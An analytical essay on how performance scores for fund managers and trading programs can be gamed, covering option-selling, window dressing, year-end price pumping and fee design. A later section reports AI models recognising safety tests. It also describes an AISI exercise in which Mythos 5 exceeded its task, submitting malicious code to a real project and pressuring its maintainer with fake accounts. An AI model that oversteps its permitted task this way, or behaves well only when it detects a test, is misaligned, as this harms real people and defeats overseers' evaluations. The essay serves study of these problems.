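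Two ordinary options come close to this ideal. In one of their examples, the index has a volatility of 15 percent, an expected return 10 points above the riskless rate, and a Sharpe ratio of 0.63. For each unit of the index, the manager sells 2.58 puts with a strike 12 percent below today's price and 0.77 calls with a strike 12 percent above it. The ratio rises to 0.74, and the theoretical maximum is 0.75. Once the index has fallen by 12 percent, though, each further dollar lost on the index costs the fund $3.58, and a fall of about 37 percent leaves it with nothing. (The information ratio is open to the same trick.)

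That gain is fairly modest, and it applies to annual returns. With monthly returns, the best possible improvement in the same example is from 0.192 to 0.194. Guasoni, Huberman and Wang (2011), in *Performance maximization of actively managed funds*, likewise found that when options on a share index are fairly priced, distinguishing the improvement from luck would take thousands of monthly observations. They found larger gains when options cost more than the index's actual volatility justifies, as they often have for the S&P 500. So when performance is calculated from the true probabilities, selling fairly priced options makes a manager look only slightly better. Most of the danger comes from track records that don't yet include the loss.

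One such record belonged to Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that in 1998 claimed the highest Sharpe ratio in its industry. Hedge funds are lightly regulated, serve mostly wealthy investors and institutions, and can use options freely. Goetzmann and colleagues, relying on a *Wall Street Journal* account, report that the fund's manager promised 1 to 2 percent a month in flat or rising markets, with losses only if the shares behind its options fell by more than 30 percent. The fund seems to have sold puts on American share indexes as part of its strategy. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

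### A score that option-selling cannot raise

The same four economists looked for a score that a manager without information could not improve by trading. They describe it in Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures*. The formula, as Rácz (2019) gives it in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, is

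$$\hat\Theta = \frac{1}{(1-\rho)\,\Delta t}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\frac{1+r_t}{1+r_{ft}}\right]^{1-\rho}\right)$$

Here $r_t$ is the fund's return in period $t$, $r_{ft}$ is the riskless rate, $T$ is the number of periods, and $\Delta t$ is the length of each period in years. The parameter $\rho$ is risk aversion, usually set between 2 and 4. The score is expressed as a yearly return, so a fund that scores 3 percent is worth as much to the investor as a riskless asset that pays 3 percentage points more than the riskless rate.

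With $\rho = 3$ and an interest rate of zero, the formula raises each year's growth to the power of −2. A year of +6 percent contributes $1.06^{-2} = 0.89$ to the average, and a year of −60 percent contributes $0.4^{-2} = 6.25$. On the true probabilities, the option-selling fund therefore scores

$$\hat\Theta = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(0.9 \times 0.89 + 0.1 \times 6.25) \approx -0.177$$

or about −17.7 percent a year, much worse than its average return of −0.6 percent. Even a single crash in 40 years would make the score negative.

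If the crash has not yet happened, the measure is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(0.89) \approx 0.058$, or +5.8 percent a year. No formula that uses only past returns could do much better, because the fund's record is identical to that of a manager who really earns a safe 6 percent. The measure removes the advantage created by how the Sharpe ratio is calculated, but it can't correct for a record too short to include the crash.

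The manipulation-proof measure also removes a way of gaming the Sharpe ratio over time. Partway through an evaluation, a manager can raise the final ratio by adjusting risk to the results so far. Suppose the returns to date have a standard deviation of 15 percent and the best ratio attainable from now on is 0.6. By Goetzmann and colleagues' formula, a manager who has averaged 14 percent above the riskless rate should now aim for only about 8 percent, to keep the record smooth. One who has averaged 2 percent should aim for about 30 percent, and one with a negative average should borrow as much as possible. These adjustments have nothing to do with what the client needs. The manipulation-proof measure scores each period separately and adds the results, so a lucky or unlucky start gives the manager no reason to change the level of risk.

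Rácz also describes the doubt ratio, a warning sign that Brown and colleagues developed from the measure. It estimates how cautious an investor would have to be to choose such a smooth record, and is roughly $2\bar{x}/s^2 + 1$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average return above the riskless rate and $s$ its standard deviation. Brown and colleagues found suspiciously high ratios, above 150, in 34 of 1,710 hedge funds, and other statistical tests also flagged 27 of those 34. The option-selling fund's doubt ratio would be about 301 if its returns in good years had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, but at 3 points it would be about 134, and the fund would pass. An honest fund with very steady returns could also fail, so the ratio is more useful for deciding which funds to inspect than for determining what they did.

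### Why changing the manager's pay does not solve it

If an employer can't tell from the score whether a manager is skilled or is selling crash insurance, the employer could delay the bonus until a crash has had time to happen, or make the manager share the loss. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) examined these remedies and found that neither reliably keeps unskilled managers out.

Their argument starts with a method for imitating any record. Suppose a skilled manager can turn $1 into $x$ dollars, measured relative to a safe asset. An unskilled manager sells $x$ bets on the same event, each of which pays the buyer $1 with probability $1 - 1/x$. At a fair price the bets bring in $x - 1$ dollars. Together with the original dollar this makes $x$, enough to pay every buyer. With probability $1/x$ the bets don't pay out, and the manager keeps $x$ dollars, the same as the skilled manager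 would have. Otherwise, paying the buyers empties the fund.

To imitate an extra 6 percent a year, the manager must therefore survive with probability $1/1.06$, or 94 percent, each year. The chance of lasting ten years is 56 percent. Reporting returns every day instead of every year does not change this, because the manager can split the same risk into daily pieces. (More frequent measurement does reduce the smaller advantage from the Sharpe ratio's treatment of large gains.)

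Hedge funds commonly charge 2 percent of assets a year plus 20 percent of returns above a benchmark. In Foster and Young's example, a manager with no skill raises $100 million and sells bets that have a 10 percent chance of ruining the fund each year. Over five years he can expect to earn more than $19 million in fees, and the fund has a 59 percent chance of closing without anyone discovering what he did.

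A manager who is paid only at the end can still profit from faking outperformance. Suppose the benchmark doubles over ten years and the manager then receives 20 percent of the fund's final outperformance. By faking an extra 3 percent a year, he has a 74 percent chance of collecting $13.8 million on a $100 million fund and a 26 percent chance of collecting nothing. Requiring him to invest in the fund doesn't solve the problem either. He can cancel out his stake with private trades, and even if he cannot, the stake doesn't change his expected wealth relative to a skilled manager's. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) extended the result to clawbacks, which make managers return earlier bonuses after a loss.

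A penalty is the most promising remedy, since it can leave the manager worse off than before he started. To make it enforceable, the client asks for a deposit, say $10 million, which the manager forfeits if the fund fails. But a skilled manager who can beat the safe asset by 6 percent a year could have invested that $10 million privately and earned an extra $7.9 million over ten years. He will accept the contract only if the fee is larger than that. The unskilled manager has a 44 percent chance of losing the deposit and a 56 percent chance of earning the fee, so he breaks even at a fee of $7.9 million too. The two conditions are the same in general. If $X$ is the total growth that the skilled manager achieves relative to the safe asset, $D$ is the deposit and $F$ is the fee, then

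$$F > D(X-1) \quad \text{(skilled)}, \qquad \frac{F}{X} > D\left(1 - \frac{1}{X}\right) \quad \text{(unskilled)}$$

and multiplying the second by $X$ gives the first. Any deposit large enough to keep out the unskilled manager keeps out the skilled one as well.

This last step applies only to managers who want the fee. Each condition compares the fee with what the manager gives up or risks, and an agent that gains nothing from fees and loses nothing with a deposit would have nothing to compare. The step also assumes that managers are indifferent to risk, and a cautious impostor would be easier to deter. But a program scored on a few years of returns could learn to imitate skill with the same bets without wanting anything, and Foster and Young note that managers who sincerely believe they are skilled can do investors the same harm as con artists.

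The part of the result about pay applies to the firm that sells an AI agent's services, because the firm wants fees, but the part about records applies to the agent too.

In *The Tried-Stone Scheme and a Million-Dollar Bet*, Lagziel and Lehrer (2016) describe a scheme that compensates skilled managers for the investment return they lose on their deposits. The deposits go into a pool, which the client divides according to results, so a skilled manager can expect to win some of the weaker managers' money. The scheme separates good managers from bad ones after a single period, provided that nobody can more than double the money in that period. If one manager can, while another loses everything, no contract based on their returns will separate them. Lagziel and Lehrer present this as a study of what is possible, not a recommendation, and the scheme still relies on managers who care about losing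 their deposits.

*Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* suggests another solution, looking at the manager's positions and strategy as well as the returns. A client who sees that a fund has sold a large number of puts can work out what a 40 percent fall in the market would do to it before one happens. This is even easier with a trading program, because its developer can run it through thousands of simulated markets, including crashes. The simulations make up for the short record, but the evaluation still depends on how much weight the score gives to the crashes.

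### Hedging programs with nothing to gain

François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?* with programs meant to reduce risk. A bank that has sold a call option loses money if the share price rises. To offset this loss, it holds some of the shares and adjusts the number as the price moves. The standard method, delta hedging, sets the number by how strongly the option's value responds to the share price. If the option gains 50 cents when the share gains $1, the bank holds half a share. In deep hedging, a neural network learns from simulated markets how many shares to hold.

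François and colleagues simulated a share starting at $100, using a model fitted to the S&P 500 from 2016 to 2020. The option ran for 63 trading days, had a strike of $100, and cost $3.16. They trained each network on 400,000 simulated price paths and tested it on 100,000 new ones. The networks adjusted their holdings daily and could borrow up to $100.

Each network minimised the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the hedging error $\xi$, which is what the bank owes on the option minus what its hedging portfolio is worth:

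$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = E\left[\,\xi \mid \xi \ge \text{VaR}_\alpha\,\right]$$

The value at risk, $\text{VaR}_\alpha$, is the smallest level that the error stays at or below with probability at least $\alpha$. CVaR at 95 percent is the average result in the worst 5 percent of cases, and CVaR at 50 percent is the average over the worse half. CVaR at 1 percent leaves out only the best 1 percent of cases, so it is close to an ordinary average. For the same option-selling fund, CVaR is a loss of 60 percent at the 90 percent level, 7.2 percent at the 50 percent level, and 0.7 percent at the 1 percent level.

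The networks behaved very differently depending on the level:

| CVaR level | Cases that count | Rank correlation with the standard hedge | Average profit compared with the standard hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Worst 99% | −0.27 | +$1.37 |
| 50% | Worst 50% | −0.27 | +$1.37 |
| 85% | Worst 15% | 0.94 | −$0.04 |
| 95% | Worst 5% | 0.97 | −$0.37 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the network always held more shares when the standard hedge did. At 50 percent and below, the networks had largely stopped hedging and were speculating. They earned an average of $1.37 more than the standard hedge, which is large compared with the option price of $3.16, but they risked very large losses. At 85 percent and above, the networks hedged much like the standard method, with improvements.

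The networks received no fees and had no careers or reputations, so the failure passes the replacement test about as cleanly as an experiment allows. It differs somewhat from the option-selling fund's failure because the simulations contained plenty of bad outcomes, so nothing was hidden from the developers. The score let gains in ordinary cases offset disasters, and at the 1 percent level it measured little more than average profit. A person who understood that the job was hedging might have questioned the instruction.

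François and colleagues tested no level between 50 and 85 percent, so their experiment does not show where the change happens. At the 95 percent level, the network reduced the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases by $0.12 compared with the standard hedge, but gave up $0.37 of average profit, a tradeoff some banks would reasonably reject.

Another approach is to change the simulated market instead of the score. Buehler, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Hedging*, showed that, under one common measure of risk and without trading costs, the learned strategy splits into a true hedge and a speculative part unrelated to the option. They remove the speculative part by training the network in a market where no asset is expected to earn more than the riskless rate, so there is nothing to gain on average from speculating. François and colleagues suspect that this may not always be enough,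 though they did not test the method. At the 50 percent level, the speculative part looked almost the same as the profit opportunities the method is meant to remove, but it did not meet their formal definition.

### Later tests

A year later, the same team found no speculation in a more realistic setting. In *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface*, François, Gauthier and colleagues (2025) trained networks to hedge a straddle, which combines a call and a put, by trading a second option as well as the shares. Without trading costs, the network trained on CVaR at 95 percent lost an average of $0.51 in the worst 5 percent of cases, compared with $1.93 for the standard method. Its departures from the standard hedge were risky as measured by CVaR, so they could not have come from exploiting losses that CVaR ignores.

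This does not overturn the earlier result, because the team had changed the score to prevent speculation. They had seen networks adopt doubling strategies, which raise the stakes after each loss to win the money back, producing frequent small gains and an occasional very large loss. In the new study they therefore added a penalty whenever the shortfall at any point exceeded the initial value of the hedging portfolio. They also checked for speculation only under CVaR at 95 percent and under a measure that squares shortfalls and ignores gains. The results therefore don't show what the networks would have done without the penalty and with CVaR at 50 percent. They do show that a developer who knows about the problem can design a score that avoids it, at least in simulation.

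There is less evidence from real markets, which may differ from simulated ones. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker*, Chen (2026) trained a hedging program on historical S&P 500 option data and tested it on the years 2018 to 2023. The program reduced CVaR by 3.1 percent compared with delta hedging, and did better than the same program trained in simulated markets. But it did so partly by leaving some risk unhedged. When the options it was hedging would lose money in a rising market, it bought too few shares to cover them, especially after prices had fallen, which in effect left it betting on further falls.

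Such a bet pays off in a crash, so it may be sensible protection for a program scored on its worst losses. It could equally be a pattern that happened to suit those six years. Chen has only one test path and says the advantage depends on market conditions. *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026), which also uses real S&P 500 options for training, cautions that results from this family of training methods need robustness checks. Testing the program on several separate crashes would help distinguish protection from luck, but real crashes are rare, so a developer who relies on real data must still judge tail risk from a short record.

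## Scores taken on known dates: window dressing and year-end price pumping

A fund's record can look too good because a rare loss hasn't happened yet, or because the manager knows the date of the next measurement and prepares for it. Clients pay special attention to a fund's return up to the last day of a quarter or year, and to the list of shares it held on that day. In window dressing, the manager changes that list shortly before the reporting date by selling shares that have done badly and buying ones that have done well. In price pumping, the manager buys more of a share the fund already owns just before the market closes, which pushes up the closing price used to value the fund's whole holding. Regulators regard price pumping as illegal. Window dressing is widely thought dishonest, but its legal status is less clear.

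### Tidying the list of holdings

*Window Dressing by Pension Fund Managers* (Lakonishok, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) studied 769 pension funds with total assets of $129 billion at the end of 1989. The managers sold poorly performing shares disproportionately often, especially in the fourth quarter, when the funds' sponsors examine the portfolios closely. Selling a share after it has fallen does not undo the loss, so Lakonishok and colleagues infer that sponsors judge managers on their individual picks as well as on the total return.

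Lynch, Puckett and Yan (2014), in *Institutions and the turn-of-the-year effect*, found that pension funds sold unusually large amounts of small, poorly performing shares in the last trading days of December. Many investors have an innocent reason to sell losing shares in December, because the losses reduce their tax bill. But American pension funds generally pay no tax on investment gains, so tax is a poor explanation for their sales. A manager who reviews the portfolio once a year, in December, might still make the same sales in good faith.

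Agarwal, Gay and Ling (2014), in *Window dressing in mutual funds*, looked for funds whose reported holdings did not fit their returns. They used 59,060 quarterly reports from 2,623 American stock funds between 1998 and 2008. For each report, they calculated what the fund would have earned if it had held its end-of-quarter holdings all quarter, and subtracted what it actually earned. If a fund returned 2 percent and its end-of-quarter holdings would have returned 9 percent, the gap is 7 percentage points, which suggests that the fund bought its best-performing stocks after they had risen. The average gap was 0.72 percentage points and the median was 0.18.

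The gap tended to be wider when the manager had done badly in the first two months of the quarter and had shown little skill before. In the tenth of funds with the widest gaps, buying winners and selling losers cost about 0.14 percent of assets a quarter. In the following quarter, these funds did 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points worse than other funds, after adjustments for risk, past performance and estimated skill. That is more than the trades cost, so some of the shortfall may come from poor management that the adjustments missed.

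A momentum fund, which buys recent winners because it expects them to keep rising, would also show a gap. Agarwal and colleagues argue that such a fund buys winners throughout the quarter, while a window dresser waits until the end. In most of their tests, the suspected funds' returns moved more closely with those of recent winners in the last month of the quarter. The average gap was also 0.36 points wider in quarters that ended in December, though tax selling could explain that difference. The last-month pattern is harder to attribute to tax selling because it followed each fund's own reporting calendar.

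By contrast, Hu, McLean and colleagues (2014), in *The Year-End Trading Activities of Institutional Investors*, used records of daily trades and found that institutions were no more likely than usual to buy past winners or sell past losers at the end of a quarter or year. Agarwal and colleagues reply that those records cover whole fund families, which could hide window dressing by a few funds, and that many funds report on dates other than the end of a calendar quarter. Both results could be right if the practice is confined to a minority of weak managers.

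Clients respond to the lists. Among funds with similar performance, one with an extra 10 percent of its money in losers took in less new money the next quarter, by about 1 percent of its assets. But clients who see a poor return beside a list of winners might suspect a trick, so it is not obvious why a manager would window dress. Agarwal and colleagues think the manager is betting that the fund will do well before the list comes out, which can be up to 60 days after the quarter ends. If it does, clients seem to credit the manager with better choices. If it does badly, they send less money than they would have if the fund had not window dressed.

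### Raising the closing price

Suppose a $1 billion fund holds $50 million of a thinly traded stock. In the last minutes of the year, the manager buys $1 million more, which lifts the price by 2 percent. The fund now values its original holding at $51 million, and the $1 million gain adds 0.1 percentage points to its recorded return for the year. When the price falls back, the fund loses about $20,000 on the shares it bought to produce that gain.

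The next year starts from the inflated value, so the $1 million comes off that year's return. Pumping therefore moves returns from the next year into the current one and slightly reduces the total. A manager who pumped by the same amount every December would gain only the first time. Anyone who buys into the fund at the inflated price also overpays, including savers whose plans invest automatically at the end of the month.

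Carhart, Kaniel and colleagues (2002), in *Leaning for the Tape*, looked for this pattern in the daily returns of 2,829 American share funds from 1985 to 1997. They compared each fund with the S&P 500 around the ends of years, quarters and months:

| Period ending | Last trading day | Next trading day |
|---|---|---|
| Year | +0.53% | −0.25% |
| Other quarters | +0.16% | −0.12% |
| Other months | +0.02% | +0.07% |

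On the last day of the year, 80 percent of funds beat the index, and 37 percent did the next day. The swings were largest in funds that held small companies, whose share prices are easiest to move. In a separate set of indices covering 1992 to 2000, funds holding small, fast-growing companies gained 4.35 percentage points a year over the four quarter-end days and lost 3.45 over the days that followed.

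Tax selling can't explain the price jumps in March, June and September, though it might explain the one around the new year. Automatic contributions from pay cheques would affect every month, not just the last month of each quarter. The timing within the day also points to pumping. In the last half-hour of the year, shares in the smallest fifth of companies rose by an extra 1.12 percent, and the number of trades across the market was 17 percent above normal.

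Carhart and colleagues expected some managers to pump prices so as to finish just ahead of the S&P 500, but they found no bulge in returns just above the index. Of 15,541 yearly returns, 86 fell 0.1 points short of the index, 81 matched it and 74 beat it by 0.1 points. The funds already having the best years rose most. The top 5 percent beat the index by 1.11 percent on the last day of the year, compared with 0.62 percent for the rest. Because investors favour the top funds when placing new money, a little extra return helps a fund most when it is already near the top.

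Carhart and colleagues could not see who placed the orders, and a fund can benefit from pumping done by others. If several managers own the same share and one of them pushes up its price, all their funds rise. InvestmentNews' *SEC probing funds for "portfolio pumping"* quotes a suggestion that some managers may simply benefit from a pattern the market produces. To narrow down who was responsible, Carhart and colleagues compared shares held by the top tenth of funds with others of similar size and recent performance, and found that the top funds' shares were inflated by about 0.25 percent more at the year's end. Mutual funds were therefore probably responsible for some of the pumping, though hedge funds or pension funds with the same holdings could have contributed.

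Using daily trading records, Hu and colleagues found that institutions bought less than usual at the end of the year, and that prices rose because they sold even less. The institutions still tended to buy shares in which they already had large positions, as they would if they were pumping prices. A manager could also delay a sale until January to protect the closing price, which has a similar effect on the manager's record to buying more shares but is much harder to prove.

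Some cases were far larger than the averages. According to PLANSPONSOR's *Mutual Fund Trading Under Scrutiny*, an SEC official said investigators had found evidence of pumping in 30 to 40 funds, whose value had risen 3 to 5 percent on the last day of a quarter.

### Measuring on unpredictable dates

In the example, pumping pays because one day's price determines the whole year's score. Suppose the client instead averages the fund's recorded value over several of the year's 250 or so trading days, drawn at random once the year is over. A purchase on any one day now raises the average by an expected $4,000 ($1 million divided by 250), however many days the client draws. This is less than the $20,000 it costs. Pumping every day would raise the average by $1 million, but the losses would reach about $5 million by the end of the year. (A purchase on the very last day would still push its cost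 into the next year, but for a gain of only 0.0004 percent of the fund.)

Mutual funds already publish a price every day, so clients could do this without new data. An average of values gives more weight to gains made early in the year. A client who minds this could instead average many one-year returns that start and end on different dates.

The bottom row of the table is the closest thing to a test of this remedy. Few people rank funds on their returns to the end of April or August, and funds' prices showed almost no distortion on those dates. The evidence from individual shares is more mixed. The smallest companies' shares rose by an extra 0.22 percent in the last half-hour of trading in months that didn't end a quarter, nearly as much as the 0.26 percent at the end of a quarter. But funds holding small companies lost little of their month-end gain the next day, which suggests that much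 of it had a cause other than price pumping.

Random dates are harder to use for holdings, because frequent disclosure lets rivals copy or anticipate a fund's trades. A client can instead check each list of holdings against the fund's daily returns, as Agarwal and colleagues did, because those returns depend on what the fund held all quarter, even if the manager rearranged the portfolio just before disclosing it.

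### Pumping without a motive

An agent with no private payoff can still pump prices if its score depends on a snapshot, it can tell when the snapshot will be taken, and training or selection rewards behaving differently at that time. A program that can read a calendar and is trained to maximise a fund's value on 31 December meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on the market it is trained in. Many simulated markets fill orders at historical prices, so the program's purchases never move the price and it would not learn to pump. In live trading, or in a simulation where purchases move prices, buying at the close would raise the score and training would reinforce it.

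Selection could favour pumping even among programs that learn nothing. If a firm keeps the programs with the highest recorded returns at the end of the year, any program that happened to buy more of its thinly traded holdings in the last few minutes of trading would have a slight advantage.

An agent scored only on returns would avoid window dressing, because the trades cost money and cannot change the returns already earned. An agent would window-dress if a reviewer rated its list of holdings each quarter and the developer trained it on those ratings.

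None of this requires an intention to deceive. The program that buys at the close misleads the client even if it has no representation of the client. But intention affects what happens after the client changes the dates. A program with a learned habit of buying on 31 December would keep doing so at a loss until further training removed the habit. An agent that reasoned about how the client was judging it would try to work out the new dates.

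Human managers also have reasons not to pump. Patel and Sarkissian (2021) found that year-end inflation was 45 percent lower in funds run by teams than in funds run by one person, and they attribute this mainly to the influence of colleagues. Fines may also deter pumping. In August 2001 the SEC settled its first pumping case, fining ABN Amro and Oechsle International Advisors $200,000 each for failing to supervise employees (PLANSPONSOR, *SEC Settles First-Ever Portfolio Pumping Case*, 2001). *The rise and fall of portfolio pumping among U.S. mutual funds* (Duong and Meschke, 2020) examines the sharp decline in pumping after that year. A program that is not deterred by colleagues or regulators might pump more than the manager it replaced.

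### AI models that recognise tests

Developers judge AI models partly by how they behave in invented situations, such as a chance to cheat or harm someone. If a model can tell such a test from ordinary use, the test has the same weakness as a year-end price. There is now strong evidence that models often can, much of it from system cards, the reports developers publish on a model's abilities and safety.

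Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model often recognised when it was being tested (Fortune, 2025). For Claude Haiku 4.5, released soon afterwards, Anthropic withheld the full results of tests that used variants of three extreme scenarios, in which a model could commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Haiku 4.5 remarked so often that it was in a test that Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in a real emergency, according to the explanation quoted by Willison (2025).

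Counting such remarks is an unreliable way to measure recognition. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings on Claude Mythos Preview, that model made about 30 percent more of them than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model phrased them. The count can also be too low. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of test recognition and of reasoning about being graded, which the model did not always put into words.

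Anthropic also looked at Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity and found that it largely distinguished tests from real use. The model mentioned being tested much more than earlier models did, but recognizing a test had only modest effects on its behavior. It was much like a manager who knows the reporting date and trades normally anyway.

### An attack on a real developer

A test in July 2026 shows how hard recognition can be to interpret. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and the usual safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In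 the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI says no harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then ran the model in simulated copies of the exercise. Mythos 5 frequently concluded that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar behaviour, though less prominently.

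AISI (2026) also found that newer Claude models attacked less often and that their output more often mentioned being tested. Anthropic had also found an improvement when it replayed a different incident involving Mythos 5. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions substantially less often, though still at rates Anthropic called concerning. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognized the test.

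A hypothetical example shows why better behaviour is hard to distinguish from better test recognition. Suppose a model attacks in 25 percent of runs when it believes the situation is real and in 1 percent when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20 percent of tests, the measured attack rate is about 20 percent. If a newer model behaves the same way but recognises 80 percent of tests, the measured rate falls to about 6 percent, although its behaviour in real use has not improved. A better-trained model that attacks in 6 percent of runs, whether or not it recognises the test, would have about the same measured rate.

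Researchers could distinguish the two models by separating the runs in which the model recognised the test from those in which it didn't. The first would attack far more often in the unrecognised runs, and the second would attack equally often in both. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the tests it recognises may differ in other ways from those it doesn't. A better experiment would keep the task the same and change only the clues that it is a test. AISI did something close to this with Mythos 5 by telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person. The attack rate did not fall, although the model may not have believed what it was told.

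A model can recognise a test and still do what it would have done anyway, as Sonnet 5 mostly seems to, so recognition alone does not show that good behaviour is put on for the test. Newer models attack less and talk more about testing, but these changes could have separate causes, because much of their training also differs from that of older models. Recognition does not always improve behaviour. Mythos 5 often attacked after deciding that nobody real was involved, so a test that looks artificial could make such a model seem more dangerous than it is in ordinary use.

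Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model says it suspects a simulation. This seems right, because the maintainer in July was real and the model's mistaken belief did not protect him. Good behaviour in a recognised test is weaker evidence. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case. How reassuring this is depends on whether the models would have acted the same way without any sign of a test.

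Reviewing a random sample of a model's ordinary work can help here too, because any task might then count towards its score and the model gains nothing by behaving well only in obvious tests. This works for common faults such as careless code, but less well for rare opportunities to do serious harm, which the sample may never include. Developers have to invent those situations, and the model may recognize the test from the precautions that keep real people safe, such as cutting off the internet.

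## Client money that follows past returns: forced selling, gambling and selection

After a reporting date, clients keep adding money to funds that have done well and withdrawing it from funds that have done badly. Withdrawals can force even an honest manager to sell at a bad time, and the prospect of new money can tempt a manager to gamble. Clients who move money to past winners can also favour managers who took hidden risks, whether or not those managers meant to mislead anyone.

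### Selling when prices are most wrong

Arbitrage means buying an asset where it is cheap and selling the same asset, or a close substitute, where it is expensive. In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) use German bonds to show why it usually needs capital and carries risk, although textbooks say it does neither. Two contracts to deliver the same bonds trade at DM240,000 in London and DM245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys the first and sells the second will make DM5,000 once the prices meet, after depositing DM6,500 with the two exchanges. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to DM250,000, the trader has to pay in another DM5,000. A trader who doesn't have that money has to close the trade at a loss, even though it would have made a profit once the prices met.

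Most professional arbitrage uses other people's money, and the clients seldom understand the strategy. After a loss, they can't tell whether the manager was unlucky or incompetent.

Shleifer and Vishny's model of this has three dates. Managers know that an asset is worth $V$, but their clients do not. At date 1, pessimistic traders have pushed the price below $V$. At date 2 the pessimism either deepens, with probability $q$, or disappears. At date 3 the price equals $V$ for certain, so anyone who can hold on until then will make money. While the pessimism lasts, the price is

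$$p_t = V - S_t + D_t$$

where $S_t$ is the size of the pessimism and $D_t$ is what the managers spend on the asset. They start with $F_1$ of their clients' money, and by date 2 they have

$$F_2 = F_1 - a\,D_1\left(1 - \frac{p_2}{p_1}\right)$$

If $a$ is 1, their funds shrink by exactly what they lost. If $a$ is 1.2, clients withdraw a further 20 cents for every dollar lost.

In Shleifer and Vishny's numerical example, scaled up to millions of dollars, the whole asset is worth $1,000 million and the managers have $200 million. The pessimism is $300 million at date 1, so if the managers invest everything, the price is $900 million. The pessimism then grows to $400 million. The result depends on how clients respond:

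| Clients' response to the loss | Managers' funds | Price of the whole asset | Share the managers hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the money lost | $200m | $800m | 25.0% |
| Leave the rest invested | $171m | $771m | 22.2% |
| Withdraw a further fifth of the loss | $164m | $764m | 21.4% |

The managers held 22.2 percent of the asset at date 1, when it was due to rise by 11 percent. It is now due to rise by 31 percent, and they would buy more if they had new money, but withdrawals force them to sell.

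Their sales also push the price down further. In the bottom row of the table, each extra $1 million of pessimism at date 2 lowers the price by $1.36 million. Most of this amplification comes from the managers' own losses, since the figure would be $1.29 million even with no withdrawals.

Managers can protect themselves by holding some cash at date 1, and in the example they do so if the chance of deeper pessimism is above 35 percent. At 50 percent, they invest only $174 million at first and buy more if the price falls. Forced selling is therefore most likely when managers were confident enough to invest everything at date 1.

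Some clients leave after a loss, which isn't necessarily foolish. They don't know how skilled their manager is, and a loss is reasonable evidence of low skill. If they did know, they would see the loss as a sign of a bargain and add money.

Shleifer and Vishny assume that managers want to manage as much money as possible at the end because they earn fees on it, but the forced sale doesn't depend on this assumption. If everything is invested and clients ask for their money back, an agent with no interest in fees has to sell too. In the first section's formula, a withdrawal removes some of the actions $a$ that the agent could choose but doesn't change the score or the private payoff. Better motives or a better score therefore wouldn't prevent the sale, but clients who understood the strategy might leave their money in.

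Shleifer and Vishny also expect cautious managers to sell before clients ask for their money back, because they fear that a further loss would make clients leave. The agent's aim matters more here, since an agent scored on the size of the fund might sell early to limit withdrawals, while one scored on the clients' final wealth would sell early only if waiting risked a worse sale later.

One remedy is to restrict withdrawals, as hedge funds do by locking up clients' money for one to three years. But this can leave clients stuck with a bad manager, and lenders may still demand repayment. The firm itself can also force a sale. A boss who isn't sure whether a losing trader is any good may close the trader's position before the price recovers, and the owner of a trading program could switch it off for the same reason.

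It is less certain how much this matters in practice, because clients often take time to leave, managers may have other investments that are doing well, and investors with fresh money can buy what the managers sell. Shleifer and Vishny reply that few outsiders know enough about specialised markets to step in during a crisis. In *Limits of Limits of Arbitrage*, Hombert and Thesmar derive the prediction that funds with stable funding should recover more strongly than other funds after poor returns. Testing this could help settle the matter.

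### How uneven flows reward risk

Flows can also affect how much risk a manager chooses to take. Imagine a $1 billion fund that can finish the year level with its rivals, in which case no money comes or goes. Alternatively, its manager can take a gamble with an even chance of finishing 10 percentage points ahead or 10 points behind. The gamble adds nothing to the client's average return. But if clients add 12 percent to the fund after a win and withdraw 4 percent after a loss, the expected inflow is

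$$0.5 \times 12\% - 0.5 \times 4\% = 4\%$$

or $40 million. At the average active fund's charge of 0.64 percent, that is worth $256,000 a year to the fund company. If clients instead added 4 percent after a win and withdrew 12 percent after a loss, the gamble would cost the fund $40 million on average, and the manager would avoid it.

(The 12 percent is realistic for the best funds. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found that new money increased the size of the top 5 percent of American share funds by nearly that much over the following year. The 4 percent is invented.)

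More generally, let $\varphi(r)$ be the flow that follows a return of $r$ relative to rivals. A small gamble with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average of zero changes the expected flow by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varphi''(r)\,\sigma^2$$

This is positive where the curve is convex (gets steeper as returns rise) and negative where it is concave (flattens as returns rise).

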